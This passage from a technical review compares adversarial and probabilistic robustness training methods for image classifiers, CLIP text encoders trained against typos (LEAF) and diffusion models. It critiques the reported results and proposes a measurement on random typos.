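The methods also differ in training time. One pass through the training data took 3 seconds with ordinary training or random noise, 30 with PGD, 61 with CVaR and 160 with AT-PR. At these rates, the full 100 passes take 5 minutes with random noise and nearly four and a half hours with AT-PR. CVaR took about twice as long as PGD in this comparison because it tries 20 random perturbations per image, although *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes its CVaR-based method as needing considerably less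 computation than adversarial training.

AT-PR takes longer to train but brings little extra benefit. Its inventors trained 38 models and report larger gains in probabilistic robustness than worst-case training gives. In *PRBench*, however, it leads PGD at 0.1 by only 0.42 points, though it also loses less clean accuracy. KL-PGD scores slightly higher than AT-PR on all images and trains in a sixth of the time.

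### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

A newer method, from *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), gives up some protection against attacks to gain more against random noise. It treats adversarial examples as random draws from a product of two distributions. The first, p_dis, is a Gaussian around the original image, so its density is higher for smaller perturbations. The second, p_vic, is proportional to exp(c·L), so its density is higher for inputs with a higher loss L. The method samples from the product using Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise.

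The theory behind the method is a lower bound on R that depends on how far apart the two distributions are, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Written out, most of the terms cancel and leave

R ≥ 1 − E[L(x′)] / L_min, with x′ drawn from p_dis,

where L_min is the lowest loss at which the label can be wrong, which is never less than ln 2. This is Markov's inequality. If the average loss under Gaussian noise is 0.07, for example, at most about 10% of the noisy copies can be misclassified. The way to raise the bound is therefore to lower the average loss under random noise, and that is training on random perturbations under another name.

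The practical version instead trains on adversarial examples drawn from the product of the two distributions, and weights each by exp(−βL) so that extreme cases count for less. With the suggested β of 0.001, an example with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of one with no loss, so the method is close to ordinary adversarial training with a noisier attack.

The table compares it with PGD training and AT-PR in two of the four settings tested. R again counts only images classified correctly without noise.

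| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under a PGD attack | R, noise 0.1 | R, noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| | AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| | Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 92.06% | 58.99% |
| | AT-PR | 48.47% | 22.02% | 92.11% | 61.58% |
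| | Probabilistic | 49.95% | 17.26% | 92.28% | 67.12% |

The new method has the highest R in all four settings and at every noise level. At 0.1 its lead over PGD is tiny. At 0.2 its lead is 3.6 points in one setting and 8.1 in the other, but its accuracy under attack is 13.3 and 6.8 points lower, respectively. Raising R and raising accuracy under attack are therefore partly separate goals, and *PRBench*'s suggestion that strong adversarial training is enough may not hold for large perturbations.

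The effect of the weights is less clear. Removing them lowered R at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% for WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, but made almost no difference for ResNet-18 on the same data (59.78% with the weights and 59.83% without). Weights that differ by half a per cent seem unlikely to produce a gain of three points, which could be chance variation between training runs. The comparison also omits networks trained on random noise, the baseline that the method's own theory suggests.

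### Text encoders trained against typos

All of these results concern image classifiers with noise on their pixels. Applying the same recipe directly to a text-to-image model would be very expensive, because the attack would have to generate pictures for every typo it considered, again and again during training. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid this by training only the text encoder. Their method, LEAF, adjusts a copy of CLIP's encoder so that a misspelled sentence gets nearly the same embedding as the original encoder gives the correct one:

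min over θ of Σ max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f_θ(S′)‖²,

where f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the copy, and S′ is any version of sentence S with one character changed. The rest of the image model needs no retraining.

Even a perfect match in training would not guarantee unchanged pictures, because training compares one vector per sentence, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives a vector for each of 77 positions.

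Training went through 80,000 captions 30 times, and the attack tried 50 positions and 50 characters per caption. On a small CLIP model, this attack took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough one. Over a full training run, that adds up to about 17 hours instead of 26 days. After a single pass through the data, accuracy under attack was nearly the same with either method (59.8% and 60.2%).

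When training did not exclude edits that create a new English word, CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Such edits can teach the encoder to give "ball" and "bell" the same embedding, even though it needs to distinguish them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared training on searched edits with training on random ones. CLIP sorted news items into four topics while an attacker changed the most damaging character. Training on random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and training on searched edits raised it by 18.7. Random edits thus gave about half the benefit, whereas random noise helped much less against attacks on image classifiers. This may be because a sentence has only a few thousand possible one-letter typos, so random draws include the harmful ones reasonably often.

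In a search task with 1,000 captions from MS-COCO, the attacker changed one or two characters to pull each caption towards an unrelated text. The table shows how often CLIP still ranked the right photograph first. The robust version had robust encoders for both text and images.

| Characters changed | Original CLIP | Robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.1% | 48.7% |
| 1 | 37.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 30.7% | 40.2% |

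The image-generation tests used the LEAF encoders in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The attacker looked for the edits that moved a caption's embedding furthest from the original, and a separate CLIP model scored how well the pictures matched the correct caption. With SDXL, the LEAF encoders gave higher CLIP scores than the original encoders whenever the attacker changed at least one character. In an illustration with five captions, each with two characters changed, the original SDXL drew something completely different for two of the captions. With the LEAF encoders, all five pictures resembled the originals, though one had the wrong number of objects.

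These scores describe the most damaging typo that a search could find. Suppose 200 of 1,000 equally likely typos are harmful. If training repaired all of them except the worst, R_M would rise from 0.80 to 0.999, but an attack would still find the same typo. If training repaired only the worst and the next worst was only mildly harmful, the scores under attack would improve, but R_M would rise by 0.001. Real training presumably falls between these extremes, but the published scores don't show where.

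### Damaged embeddings as training data

In *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025) train the image generator and leave the text encoder unchanged. They either set the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens to zero or multiply them by random noise. They aim to imitate the effect of typos while separating the image generator's weaknesses from the encoder's.

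They tried this while training Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL to draw particular objects, such as one specific backpack, from a handful of photographs. GPT-4o wrote misspelled test prompts such as "a phoo of sks bckpack", where "sks" is the code word for the object. For each prompt, they measured how close the picture was to one of the training photographs in CLIP's embedding space. Averaged over the objects, the models trained with damaged embeddings did better than the normally trained model in 64.96% of cases for Stable Diffusion 3 and 65.98% for SDXL. The paper concludes that the method significantly improves robustness.

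The figures don't support that conclusion. A prompt counts as a success if either of the two new models beats the normal one, which would happen two-thirds of the time by chance if all three were equally good. For the backpack and Stable Diffusion 3, 31 of 49 prompts counted as successes, but the model trained with zeroed embeddings beat the normal one on only 24, and the model trained with noise on only 16.

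Training on damaged embeddings could still work, but the damage may need to be closer to what a real typo causes. A misspelled word usually gives the image model a different embedding, not an empty one, so the embeddings of misspelled captions would be a more natural starting point.

### Measuring the effect on random typos

The LEAF encoders are public, so making the missing measurement would mainly take computing time. A tester could take 400 random captions, add one random typo to each, and run ProTIP's image test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, first with the original encoder and then with the LEAF one. At 60 pictures per prompt, testing each encoder would take up to 48,000 pictures, or about 27 hours on one graphics card at two seconds per picture. Each average score would have a standard error of about 0.02, small enough to detect an improvement of ten points.

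Some details could easily spoil the comparison:

- The two encoders need the same typos. If each one's own similarity threshold decided which typos to keep, the LEAF encoder would keep more of the difficult ones, because it moves embeddings less.
- An encoder that made the pictures from correct prompts worse could gain robustness on paper, so the tester should also report the CLIP scores for correctly spelled prompts.
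- A spelling corrector in front of the original encoder belongs in the test as a third option. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that attackers can easily defeat such correctors, but random typos don't fight back, and a corrector needs no training of the image model at all.
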